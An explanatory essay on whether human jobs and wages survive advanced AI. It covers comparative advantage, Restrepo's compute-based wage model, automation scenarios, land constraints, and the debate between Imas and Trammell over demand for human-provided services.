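Some economists think scarcity would keep people employed even if AI were better than they are at everything, because there would be a limited number of machines and computers to do the work. For example, a drone might be able to do an entire house survey, but it could not survey two houses at once, and the computers that steer it could be doing other work. There might therefore still be work for a human surveyor.

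### Comparative advantage

Smith (2024) makes the best-known version of the argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his blog, Noahpinion. He borrows a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but hires him anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals. The secretary has a comparative advantage in typing because he gives up less by doing it than the investor does. Even someone who is worse than everyone else at everything has a comparative advantage in something.

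Smith applies this to compute, the computing capacity that AI runs on. The supply is limited at any moment, and human brains and muscles don't use any. Suppose a unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 in an hour. The AI is five times as productive as the human doctor, but using it for medicine gives up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medicine. It makes more sense for the human doctor to see the patient while the AI does the engineering, since together they produce $2,200.

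The doctor keeps her job, but in this example her pay can't stay above $400 an hour. One AI appointment is worth five of hers, so if patients became rich enough to value her hour at more than $400, an hour of AI medicine would be worth more than $2,000, and the owners of the compute would move it from engineering into medicine. Her pay could also fall. If new data centres made compute so plentiful that a unit was worth only $500 in its other uses, owners would move it into medicine until her hour was worth $100. She would still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but she would earn half her old pay.

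For this reason, Barnett (2025) objects in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, including one too low to buy food. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, another reply to Smith, argues more broadly that his model depends on simplifying assumptions that no longer hold once AI is strong enough.

Smith expects compute to keep its value. He argues that more AI makes society richer, and that richer people spend more, which raises the value of AI's best uses. If average income reached $10 million a year, he writes, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. In the example above, a $2,000 appointment is possible only if a unit of compute is worth at least $10,000 elsewhere. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had only called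 this future possible, and that it requires some limit on AI that does not apply to people.

Compute is such a limit, but its supply is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open models. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, so 171 million of them could work as many hours as about 700 million full-time workers.

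### Restrepo's model

What would compute be worth if there were vastly more of it? Pascual Restrepo, who developed the task model of automation with Acemoglu, has worked this out formally. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from two premises. The first is that AGI exists, in the sense that a finite amount of compute is enough to do any kind of work, including physical work through machines. It might still be a waste of compute to do it. The second is that the total amount of compute keeps growing without limit. (Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.)

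He then divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. The economy cannot keep growing without bottleneck work, and if the amount of it stayed fixed while output grew, its price would rise without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science, logistics and national security. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, and the price of that work would not rise without limit. He suggests that this kind includes arts and crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and academic economics.

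Comparative advantage doesn't imply that AI should specialise in some bottleneck work and leave the rest to people, though it may seem to. To see why, imagine an economy of 100 people that produces only delivered meals. Each meal takes an hour of cooking and an hour of delivery, whether a person or a machine does the work.

| Who can do what | Meals per hour | Each person's hourly pay | People's share of income |
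|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 50 | Half a meal | 100% |
| 1,000 machines can cook, only people can deliver | 100 | One meal | 100% |
| 1,000 machines can do both | 550 | Half a meal | 9% |
| 10,000 machines can do both | 5,050 | Half a meal | 1% |

When machines can only cook, deliveries are so scarce that the people delivering meals receive the whole value of the deliveries, and 900 of the machines stand idle. Once machines can also deliver, their owners put the idle ones to work and divide the machines between cooking and delivery. People can still deliver meals, but an hour of their work is now worth only what the same work would be worth from a machine.

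This is consistent with David Ricardo's theory of trade, the source of the idea. In his example with two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialise. When a tiny country trades with a huge one, the huge one makes both goods and sets their prices. People in an economy with AGI are in the same position as the tiny country.

Restrepo derives five results for an economy that has AGI and ever more compute:

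1. AI does all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too.
2. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves.
3. Output becomes a sum of what compute produces and what people produce, and it grows as fast as compute does.
4. A worker's pay settles at the value of the compute that would replace her, or below it.
5. Labour's share of income falls toward zero.

The meal economy fits this pattern because its output is half the number of machines plus half the number of people. Before machines could deliver, production required both people and machines, so more machines could raise people's pay. Once machines can deliver, adding more of them produces more meals but doesn't raise people's pay.

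Pay could still rise if AI also does scientific research. Restrepo extends the model to include this case, and his equations imply that better technology then raises the value of both human and machine work. If research made every hour of work 10% more productive each year, wages would also rise by 10% a year. Compute would still grow faster than the human workforce, so labour's share of income would shrink. This version of the model comes closest to Smith's $300 haircuts.

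### What an hour of work is worth in chips

When AI also does a worker's job, her wage is W = A × CEU. CEU, for "compute-equivalent units", is the amount of compute needed to replicate her work, measured here in operations per second. A is the extra output from one more unit of compute, which in a competitive market equals the rental price of that unit. If she can do several kinds of task, CEU refers to the one that takes the most compute, because doing that task saves the most compute.

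Suppose a chip that performs a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, rents for $2 an hour. A worker whose job takes one such chip to replicate would earn $2 an hour, or $4,000 for a 2,000-hour year. A worker whose job takes 10¹⁸ operations a second to replicate, or 1,000 chips, would earn $2,000 an hour, or $4 million a year.

Nobody knows which jobs would be at which end of this range, and the ranking could look strange. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, draws on the observation that tasks people find effortless, such as walking or handling objects, often take far more computing than tasks they find hard. He gives rough figures of 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations a second for reasoning and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for dexterous physical work. If so, at $2 per chip-hour, a job of pure reasoning might pay at most two cents an hour, while a plumber whose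 work took 10¹⁷ operations a second could earn $200 an hour.

The cost of replicating a job is also falling. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance on tests of maths, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the cost of replicating the $2,000-an-hour worker fell as fast, it would be about $12 an hour after two years. The cost of replicating jobs may not fall as fast as the price of performance on tests. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's chapter, cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. It found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if costs halved every year. But a 13-fold fall in one year is equal to almost four years of halving.

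### How much compute it takes to shrink labour's share

Restrepo compares the computing power of machines with the computing power needed to replicate all human work. He estimates that machines can perform about 10²¹ operations a second today and cites a speculative long-run estimate of 10⁵⁴. For human work, he multiplies billions of people by 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second each, though elsewhere in the chapter his range for one brain starts at 10¹⁶.

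With 8 billion people, human compute comes to between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷. That is far more than all the machines have. Labour's share of income can be no higher than the human part of the total:

| Machine compute (operations a second) | Highest possible labour share at 10¹⁵ a person | Highest possible labour share at 10¹⁸ a person |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 10²⁵ | 44% | 99.9% |
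| 10²⁸ | 0.08% | 44% |
| 10³¹ | Almost zero | 0.08% |

The top row means that if AGI arrived tomorrow and needed as much compute as a brain, there would be too few chips to replace most people. Compute would have to grow 8,000-fold from 10²¹ before the labour share had to fall to half, or 8 million-fold if each person were equivalent to 10¹⁸. The row does not describe today's economy, where AI cannot do every task and the owners of land and buildings also earn income.

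Some of that growth has already happened. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives the total for January 2026, which is about 1.5 × 10²² operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach the low estimate of human compute in about six years and the high estimate in about twelve. Thompson and colleagues doubt that it can. Chips' performance per dollar has been improving more slowly, so more of any further growth would have to come from higher spending.

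Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports that all human brains combined amount to roughly 10¹⁸ operations a second, but that is Restrepo's upper figure for a single brain. If it were the total for everyone, today's machines would have a thousand times as much compute as humanity, and the labour share in an economy with AGI would be about 0.1% from the start.

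Bara argues that workers' share of income need not fall to zero. If machines could never do some essential physical work, people would keep a fixed share, which is half in his example. This replaces Restrepo's first premise with a more hopeful one. If physical work can be automated but takes a great deal of compute, people keep that work only until compute catches up. Bara's illustration puts that 92 years away, but it treats the world's 10²² operations a second as a yearly total. With the units corrected, compute catches up with his half a million workers in about six years. For 3 billion workers, it takes about fifty years at his growth rate of 22% a year, or nine if compute triples every year.

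### Jobs that are not worth automating

Restrepo thinks that much of today's work may prove to be supplementary and may never be automated. Compute might go to mastering fusion energy or defending the Earth against asteroids instead, leaving large parts of the labour market as they are. This formal argument resembles Altman's about made-up jobs, but it adds a reason missing from his farmer example, which is that people would keep the work because the machines that could take it would be more valuable elsewhere.

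The work people keep may pay poorly. Suppose replacing a potter takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, which costs $200 an hour at the rental price assumed above. If potters were scarce enough to earn more than that, someone could profit by automating pottery. As long as nobody does, potters must earn less than $200 an hour, and perhaps much less. Restrepo writes that people keep such work because "we already have too many workers to do it".

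A made-up job would be safe only while the worker cost less than the machine that could replace her. If the price of compute fell a hundredfold and that machine then cost $2 an hour, a potter earning $15 an hour would have to accept less than $2 or give up the job. In Restrepo's model, the price of compute eventually settles at a constant level, and so does the limit on her pay. He does not predict how low either would be.

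Thompson and colleagues point out that economic growth might stop depending on most people's work even without AGI in Restrepo's sense. AI would only need to do some set of tasks that can keep output growing on their own. All other work would then be supplementary, including work that AI could not do. They also doubt that compute can replace athletes, whose work is valuable because people do it. Restrepo argues that enough compute could replace even a therapist's human touch.

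### Workers as a group and workers one by one

Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. Suppose 100 workers with a typical mix of skills together earn $5,000 an hour without AGI, and AGI cuts this to $4,000. They could set up what he calls a no-AGI zone, work as they used to and earn $5,000 again. In a competitive market, employers would have to match that to keep them, so total pay could not stay at $4,000.

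The proof applies to total wages, not to each worker's wages. Suppose a surgeon earns $200 an hour and ten cleaners earn $20 each, for a total of $400. After AGI, the surgeon's skill might be cheap to replicate and the cleaners' skill expensive. If the surgeon then earns $50 and each cleaner $40, total wages rise to $450, but the surgeon loses three-quarters of her income. She can't restore it by moving to a no-AGI zone, because the cleaners are better off where they are and wouldn't join her.

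Another objection to Restrepo's proof is that it compares AGI with an economy that has no compute at all, which is the first row of the meal table. Workers in the second row, who had cooking machines, earned twice as much, but their wages halved when machines could also deliver meals. Today's workers are more like them than like people in an economy without computers. Thompson and colleagues make the same objection and call the benefit to workers "much less assured" than Restrepo suggests.

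### A race between automation and machines

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model the shift from partial to full automation in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank tasks by how much computing they need and assume AI automates them in that order, starting with the least demanding. In their example where wages rise and then fall by 85%, wages end up exactly where they would be with no machines, as in the meal economy.

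A second race affects when this happens. Automation spreads machines over more tasks, and investment builds more machines. If automation is faster, there are too many workers for the few tasks left to them, and wages collapse while some tasks still need people. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in step with output, which grows about 2% a year |
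| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline scenario, wages collapse even though the economy ends up growing by 18% a year. What happens to workers depends on whether there are a few tasks AI still can't do, which nobody can know in advance. Even if there are, those tasks may support only a few people. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars earns ever more, and everyone else's pay falls to what a machine would earn.

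*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) contains a similar condition, in which labour income depends on how quickly the tasks that only people can do disappear and on how much more productive AI makes people at the ones that are left.

In Korinek and Suh's calculation, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would let automation follow the baseline scenario until about year 14 and then slow it down. Wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output it could have had.

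### Land and energy

All of this assumes that the economy can build more of whatever it needs. Korinek and Suh also model a case in which some resource, such as minerals, is in fixed supply and earns 10% of all income. Even in their business-as-usual scenario, wages then peak after about ten years, and after about 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than machines. Fixed resources also undermine the no-AGI zone. Restrepo acknowledges that its residents would have to compete with the AGI economy for land and energy, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of both.

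Barnett's case centres on fixed resources. He treats AGI as an enormous increase in the number of workers. If 10% of income goes to land, multiplying both workers (human and artificial) and capital by a thousand on the same land raises output only about 500-fold. Output per worker and the wage therefore both fall by about half.

Better technology could easily make up for that, since it would only have to double productivity for each thousandfold increase in workers. Barnett expects it to do so for a while, perhaps for many years after AGI, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, which he thinks is physically impossible. The calculation shows that growth must stop at some point, but to conclude that it will stop this century, Barnett also has to assume that AGI would use up the available discoveries much faster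 than people would.

Land is the harder problem for workers. In the same example, output grows 500-fold and landowners still get a tenth of it, so rents rise 500-fold while wages halve. An hour's wage then rents a thousandth as much land as before. Technology that makes everything more productive would not change this ratio, because it raises rents and wages by the same proportion. People would instead need technology that produces food and housing on much less land.

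Barnett compares this to the world before the Industrial Revolution, when population growth kept most wages near subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive. When wages fell below that level, people died and labour became scarcer, which pushed wages back up. An AGI needs only electricity and hardware, so competition could push wages below human subsistence. In January 2025 he guessed that this had a 1 in 3 chance of happening before 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125.

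Smith shares the worry about resources and now thinks the real danger is that AI will take too much land and energy. He wants laws to limit how much of both data centres can use. He is less sure that these laws will be necessary, because chip factories keep getting more expensive, and a shortage of chips limits AI without depriving anyone of food. But if compute kept tripling every year, the shortage would not protect people for long.

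### The horses

Horses are the usual example of workers who lost their jobs despite having a comparative advantage. When motor vehicles arrived, horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, and there was still plenty to pull. But a horse isn't worth keeping if its work is worth $3 a day and its feed, stable and groom cost $5. Smith thinks urban land and the time of the people who looked after the horses mattered more than feed, which was getting cheaper. The land and the labour went to better uses. Tabarrok (2025) discusses the comparison in *What About The Horses?* because it was one of the most common responses to his argument that AGI would not make human labour worthless.

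The comparison with horses shows that a worker can have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to live on. It is less useful for predicting what happens to people afterwards, because people, unlike horses, can own property, inherit shares and vote for public benefits. A person whose wage no longer covers the rent can survive on income from any of these, so wages alone don't determine who goes hungry.

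### Income without wages

The writer Jason Crawford made this point in a reply to Barnett. Crawford agreed that comparative advantage guarantees nothing about wages, but objected to counting AI as extra workers. If AI counts as capital, more of it raises wages, as machines did throughout the industrial age. That holds as long as the machines need people, as the cooking machines did. Crawford accepts that AI may eventually be able to do a chief executive's job. By then, he expects people to act as something like a board of directors for the economy and to live on what they own.

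Barnett made a similar point at the end of his essay, writing that people could live comfortably on investments, welfare and charity. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expanded on this nine months later in *Life after work*, where they predict that wages will collapse but that most people will be much better off anyway. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is to bring about full automation as soon as possible. They compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on generous pensions. They calculate that if US output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

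Qatari citizens get those pensions because their government controls the country's gas and chooses to share the money. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of compute at the end of 2025. Many people own shares in these companies, but Lichtenberg cites a figure from Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, that 40% of Americans have no meaningful exposure to capital markets. Those Americans would depend on taxes and transfers.

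Barnett and colleagues think voters would get them. Social spending has grown in nearly every country that has become richer, and they argue that if the rich had as much political power as people believe, progressive income tax would not exist. But this happened in economies where employers and governments needed workers, and it may not continue in one where they don't. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power.

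Even Barnett and colleagues admit that people with no capital might "live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve". They consider the risk small, at least for citizens of rich democracies, but most of the world's workers live elsewhere. If AI did the work of a garment factory in Bangladesh, the income would go to the owners of data centres in other countries, and the Bangladeshi government could not tax those owners to support the workers AI had replaced.

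## Work that buyers want a person to do

Restrepo's limit on wages, the cost of the compute that could replace a worker, applies only when buyers don't mind who does the work. Few people who buy a shirt know who sewed it. But parents may want their child to learn the piano from a person, and they would not see a machine as a replacement even if it taught just as well. Work is relational when buyers value having a person do it. Altman relied on this idea when he wrote that we are hard-wired to care about other people, but he did not say how many jobs it could support.

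Imas gives the fullest argument that demand for work done by people could support many jobs, in *What will be scarce?*. He teaches at the University of Chicago and directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, one of the companies trying to build it.

### From cheap goods to human services

Suppose a family spends $60,000 a year, $50,000 of it on things that machines will soon make and $10,000 on human services such as childcare. If the price of the machine-made things falls by 80%, the family can buy twice as many of them for $20,000 and spend the other $40,000 on human services. Those services then take two-thirds of its budget, up from a sixth.

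The family could also keep its childcare as it is and buy five times as many machine-made things. Imas expects most families not to, because people want different things as they get richer, such as better restaurants and more attentive doctors. In many such services, the person is part of what they pay for. Machines can't make that part cheaper, so its price rises relative to everything else. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease and usually treat it as a problem for whoever pays for schools and hospitals. Imas thinks it would help workers, because spending and jobs would move to the services that stay expensive.

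His main example is Starbucks. Making coffee is easy to mechanise, and the company spent years automating its stores and cutting staff. Management then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded more customers to stay. This shows that customers like hospitality, but they were comparing a friendly barista with a rushed one and a coffee machine, not with a robot that could remember their names.

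Besides cafés, Imas includes teaching, nursing, childcare, therapy, hospitality and many local services, in sectors that together employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He claims less for the argument than some of its admirers do. He accepts that the labour share may fall and that a lot of income may go to land, energy and compute, but he argues that human work would remain a substantial part of rich economies. He is more worried about poorer countries that depend on making standard goods for rich ones, since automation could take away their customers.

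### What people buy as they get richer

The historical evidence for the argument comes from countries' shift from farming to factories and then to services. Two forces could have caused this shift. Machines made food and goods cheap, which left services with a larger share of spending (a price effect). People also got richer, and richer people spend a larger share of their income on services even if prices stay the same (an income effect).

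Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, separated income effects from price effects. In American household data, they found that when a typical family's total spending rises by 10%, its spending rises by about 4% on farm products, 8% on manufactured goods and 12% on services. They also fitted their model to 39 countries since the Second World War and found that income effects account for over 73% of the employment shifts it predicts within countries. Imas quotes "over 75%", the figure in a 2019 draft of the paper.

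The exact number depends on the model. The economist Timo Boppart assumed that buyers of services become less sensitive to price as they get richer, and he found that the two effects were about equal in the United States.

The larger problem is that "services" here covers nearly everything outside farming and manufacturing, including bank transfers as well as haircuts. Until recently, machines could provide few services, so people who wanted more of them had to hire more people. The data therefore show that richer people want services, but not whether they want a human to provide them.

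Data on spending by income group have the same weakness. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth. Imas notes that the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. The economist Joachim Hubmer found more generally that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on things that take a lot of labour to produce. But buyers don't see some of that labour, and diners who enjoy being served by a waiter may not care who washed the dishes.

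### T-shirts, art prints and computer games

Imas also gives a psychological reason to expect that people will keep wanting human work. He argues that we want things partly because other people want them and can't have them. More output can't satisfy this desire, just as it can't satisfy Keynes's relative needs.

Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested this with real money. They showed 118 people a T-shirt made specially for the experiment and asked how much each would pay for it. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to choose people who would not be allowed to buy one. The median offer was $2.50 when everyone could buy the shirt and $5 when some people could not.

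In a later experiment, 100 people made offers for an art print. The median offer rose from $4 to $6 when only 60 of them, chosen at random, would be able to buy it. About half the participants offered more, a quarter offered the same and the rest offered less. Another experiment by the same researchers suggests that a liking for rare things doesn't fully explain this, because offers rose with the number of people who might be shut out only if those people could have wanted the print as much as the buyer did.

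These experiments are about exclusivity, which does not require a human maker. Imas and Madarász mention factory-made limited-edition sneakers that sell for 800–1,000% more than similar versions. An owner of robots could also make a chair exclusive by building only one and destroying the design.

In newer work, Imas and Graelin Mandel tried to connect exclusivity to human work by having people bid for art prints that differed in how much AI had been involved. Bidders paid 44% more for a human-made print if it was the only copy than if there were many, but only 21% more for an AI-made one. Imas attributes the difference to AI work seeming endlessly reproducible, however few copies the seller promises to make.

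Describing the experiment on Patel's podcast, he said that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints, which conflicts with the 21% figure. In both accounts, human work gains more from being unique than AI work does, so it also loses more when there are 500 copies. The result is therefore better news for portrait painters and piano teachers than for novelists and recording artists, who earn their living from copies.

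Several other studies have found a preference for human work under some conditions. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni found in six studies that people prefer human to robotic labour more strongly for products with symbolic value, such as those that express something about the owner. In experiments described by Columbia Business School, a "human-made" label raised the value of art only when people saw it next to art labelled as AI-made. In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they did not have to spend any money.

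The experiment closest to a real market found no preference for human work. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, had people design simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent, while an AI designed others by instructing the same agent without human help. Buyers offered real money to play each game for at least a minute instead of a basic version. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those of human amateurs. Buyers also offered less for games by 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, than for the AI's.

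Some buyers knew whether a person or an AI had designed each game, and others did not. The AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than the human ones when buyers did not know and 6.0 cents more when they did. The difference between those two figures is well within chance. Informed buyers correctly recalled the designer of about 93% of the games, so they had not ignored the information.

The designers were surprised. Before they saw the AI's ideas, the amateurs expected their own games to earn 9 cents more than the AI's, and the professionals expected 17 cents more.

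These results don't show that people would be equally happy with an AI therapist, because buyers never met the designers, anyone could copy the games, and an AI had written the code for all of them. But a lot of the creative work people do online is similar, so an illustrator who never meets her clients can't count on them caring that she is human.

Even clients who care whether a person did the work need some way to check. Buyers in the experiment who were not told about the designers put the chance that a game was human-made at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the human ones. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that buyers now have to take human authorship on trust, because they often can't tell from the product. A premium for human work would tempt sellers to pass off AI work as human. Imas expects some people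 to find work certifying where things came from. Nurses and waiters don't need a certificate because people can see that they are human, at least until robots look like people.

### Doctors instead of ballerinas

Imas told Patel that doctors are a better example of relational work than performers, who tend to be the focus of discussion. A doctor deals with insurance forms and drug companies as well as patients. AI could handle the forms and the companies, and make the diagnosis too. If patients would still pay more for a person to tell them the result and support them, the doctor's job would survive as relational work.

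As with radiologists, the number of doctors would depend on demand. If only ten minutes of a half-hour appointment is conversation and AI takes over the rest, patients would have to want three times as much conversation to keep all the doctors busy. Richer patients might well pay for longer conversations, since many people complain that their doctor is always in a hurry.

Nobody knows how much buyers would pay to have a person do the work. Imas says economists would need to ask them what they would pay for a fully automated version of each service and for a version in which a person did a particular task. Without these data, we know little about how many of the 50 million American workers in teaching, care and hospitality have relational jobs. Some have their jobs because clients want a person, and others because no machine can yet lift a patient safely or keep order in a classroom.

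### A formula for labour's share

Demand for human baristas comes only from people. Patel pointed out that people who work for other people will spend part of their pay on machine-made goods, while the automated part of the economy has no reason to spend anything on baristas. He and Trammell also doubt that people would fit into automated production. A person who is thousands of times slower than the machines around her could lower the quality or speed of the whole process, even if her wage were low.

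In the extreme case, machines do all the work except what consumers specifically want from a person. They also build all the new factories, data centres and machines. Let s be the share of output that the economy reinvests, and h the share of consumption that pays for human work. Then:

labour share = h(1 − s)

For example, if the economy produces 100 and reinvests 60, consumers get the other 40. If they spend 30% of that on human work, workers receive 12, so the labour share is 12%. Only money that reaches workers counts towards h, so a $6 coffee adds $2 if the barista gets $2 and the rest goes to the landlord, suppliers and owner.

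The table shows the labour share for other combinations. Workers get about 60% of income today.

| Share of consumption spent on human work (h) | 20% reinvested | 40% reinvested | 60% reinvested | 80% reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| 30% | 24% | 18% | 12% | 6% |
| 60% | 48% | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| 90% | 72% | 54% | 36% | 18% |

If the labour share fell from 60% to 12%, output would have to grow fivefold to keep workers' total income the same. That would take about ten years at 18% annual growth, the rate the economy eventually reaches in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario. After that, workers would earn more in total than they do today, though much less than the owners of machines.

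It is hard to predict how much the economy would reinvest. Owners have a reason to reinvest more if growth is fast and returns are high. But Trammell points out that the price of machines could fall faster than their number grows. If each robot could build a hundred more in a year, robots might become so cheap that total spending on them fell, and s could stay modest even as the number of machines grew enormously.

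The reinvested share can also rise without anyone changing their habits, because people who reinvest more of their income come to own more of the wealth. Suppose two owners each have $1 million that earns 10% a year. One reinvests 90% of the income and the other 20%, and each spends 30% of the rest on human work. At first, 13.5% of their combined income goes to workers. After thirty years, the first owner has about $13 million and the second $1.8 million, and only 5.5% goes to workers.

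Imas replied that rich people have historically built fortunes and then spent them, often to win admiration, and that they would consume more if returns on investment fell. Trammell agreed that these fortunes have tended to break up, because heirs squandered the money or foundations gave it away, but he is less sure this would continue if people lived much longer. The effect also doesn't require many misers, since a few very patient investors could eventually own most of the wealth.

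### Singers in medieval Mongolia

Trammell accepts that relational work could, in principle, take almost all spending, even if people have only a mild liking for it. In his Forethought essay, he uses a simple formula for a consumer's satisfaction:

satisfaction = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide at most N units of satisfaction, however many each person has, and human work can provide at most 1. If N is 10, machine-made goods are potentially ten times as important.

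More machines can be built but not more people, so K grows while L stays fixed. Each additional machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before, so the price of these goods falls. Eventually, the price falls faster than the quantity rises, so people spend less on them in total and more of their money goes to human work. The middle column of the table shows this for L = 1.

| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Share spent on human work if N stays at 10 | Share spent on human work if N grows in step with K |
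|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

The right-hand column is closer to what Trammell expects. Inventors keep coming up with goods that no quantity of the old ones could replace, and each new good raises N. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who notices that people will soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts, while a song still takes as much singing as ever. The economist might predict that people will eventually spend nearly all their money on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost none of their money that way, because they can also buy cars and smartphones.

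Trammell makes the same point with soft drinks. The original Coca-Cola had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth now. It is still the only Coca-Cola, but other companies invented many alternatives. He thinks being human may turn out to be a similar advantage, real but too weak to stop people from spending on something new.

One of Imas's replies is that he is asking where spending and jobs go in rich countries as standard goods get cheap, not what happens to the labour share in the very long run. Trammell answered in the comments that AI will also speed up the invention of new goods, so an analysis that leaves them out can't predict the labour share. Imas seemed to agree with much of this when he later told Patel that the labour share would go to zero if the variety of machine-made goods grew fast enough and the variety of human services did not.

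Imas also argues that the decline of craftsmen doesn't show weak demand for human work. Factory-made shirts replaced handmade ones because most families were poor and the cheap shirt met their need. He thinks richer families will behave differently, and points out that billionaires already buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food.

Trammell thinks that what billionaires buy today is a poor guide to what everyone will buy once everyone is rich. The rich have spent more than the poor on human services since the Dark Ages, and we are now hundreds of times richer than people were then. Yet an American with $40,000 a year does not spend it the way a medieval English lord with the same real income did. The lord had servants and musicians partly because he could not buy a washing machine or a film.

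Performers support Trammell's argument best. The whole arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1% of American GDP, and its wages come to less than 0.6%. Teaching and nursing don't fit the Mongolian story as well, because people now spend far more on them than they did in the year 1000. But Trammell attributes this to human minds and hands being hard to replace, a difficulty that AGI would remove. Both economists could therefore agree on the history and still disagree about what will happen after AGI.

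Hubmer's study slightly supports Trammell. It confirms Imas's claim that richer Americans buy more labour-intensive things, but also finds that labour's share of US income fell as the country got richer, because technology kept creating new uses for capital.

### An evening with a person

Human services also take up the buyer's time. Someone who spends the evening at a play can't spend the same evening on a film or a game, and the alternatives keep improving. Forethought's essay uses the example of Waymo, the driverless taxi service. Trammell says many people already prefer it to an Uber with a human driver, and that those who do would not switch even if Uber were free. If the ride is better without a driver, charging less doesn't help the driver much.

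The same problem applies to anything else people can use only a limited amount of. Every dinner cooked by a person replaces one that a machine might make healthier and tastier, and handmade chairs take up room in the house that machine-made ones could fill. In Trammell's formula for this case, once an hour with machines is better than an hour with a person, people buy no human services, whatever the price.

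This objection is weaker for doctors and teachers than for actors. Hearing a diagnosis from a doctor need not take a patient longer than hearing it from a machine, and parents don't give up any of their own time if their child has a human teacher. People may also want human company for its own sake. Imas suggests that evolution favours this preference, since people who want to be with others are more likely to find a partner and have children. But people can also get company from friends for free.

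### Who would pay for it

In the earlier example, the family could spend $40,000 on people because it still had an income of $60,000. If AI had taken the job that provided that income, cheaper goods would not help much. One of Imas's readers objected that his essay assumes the gains from AI will reach most of the population, which the reader thought less likely in the United States than in Europe.

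Relational workers could not support themselves by hiring one another, just as the townspeople could not by selling each other haircuts and tennis coaching. If they spend 30% of their pay on each other's services and the rest on machine-made goods, $100 of wages leads to $30 of wages in the next round and $9 in the one after that. So in the economy where workers receive 12 out of 100, only 3.6 comes from other workers. The other 8.4 has to come from people who live on capital or government payments.

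Demand for this work depends partly on how many people can afford it. A hundred million families with modest investment income could employ a lot of piano teachers and nurses. A thousand billionaires with the same total income would probably employ far fewer, because each person has time for only so many hours of lessons or care.

Very rich people can still employ others for show. Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes the court of Louis XIV, where feasts could last a week and involve hundreds of servants dressed as figures from classical myth. Collier expects connections to decide who gets the relational jobs of the future. This would have been normal for servants at Versailles, but it would be a setback for people who hope to advance on merit.

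Governments could create more customers by giving people money or shares. A negative income tax would pay people whose earnings fall below a certain level. Imas likes that the protection would begin as soon as the law passed, but worries that a later government could withdraw it from people who had no other income. Shares would be harder to take away because people would own them, but choosing the right ones is difficult because nobody knows which companies will earn the profits from AI.

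### Jobs that the law keeps for people

Laws that reserve work for people, such as licensing rules for doctors and lawyers, may also preserve jobs that buyers would happily give to a machine. Imas told Patel that clients hire lawyers partly to have someone who takes responsibility for the work and whom they can fire.

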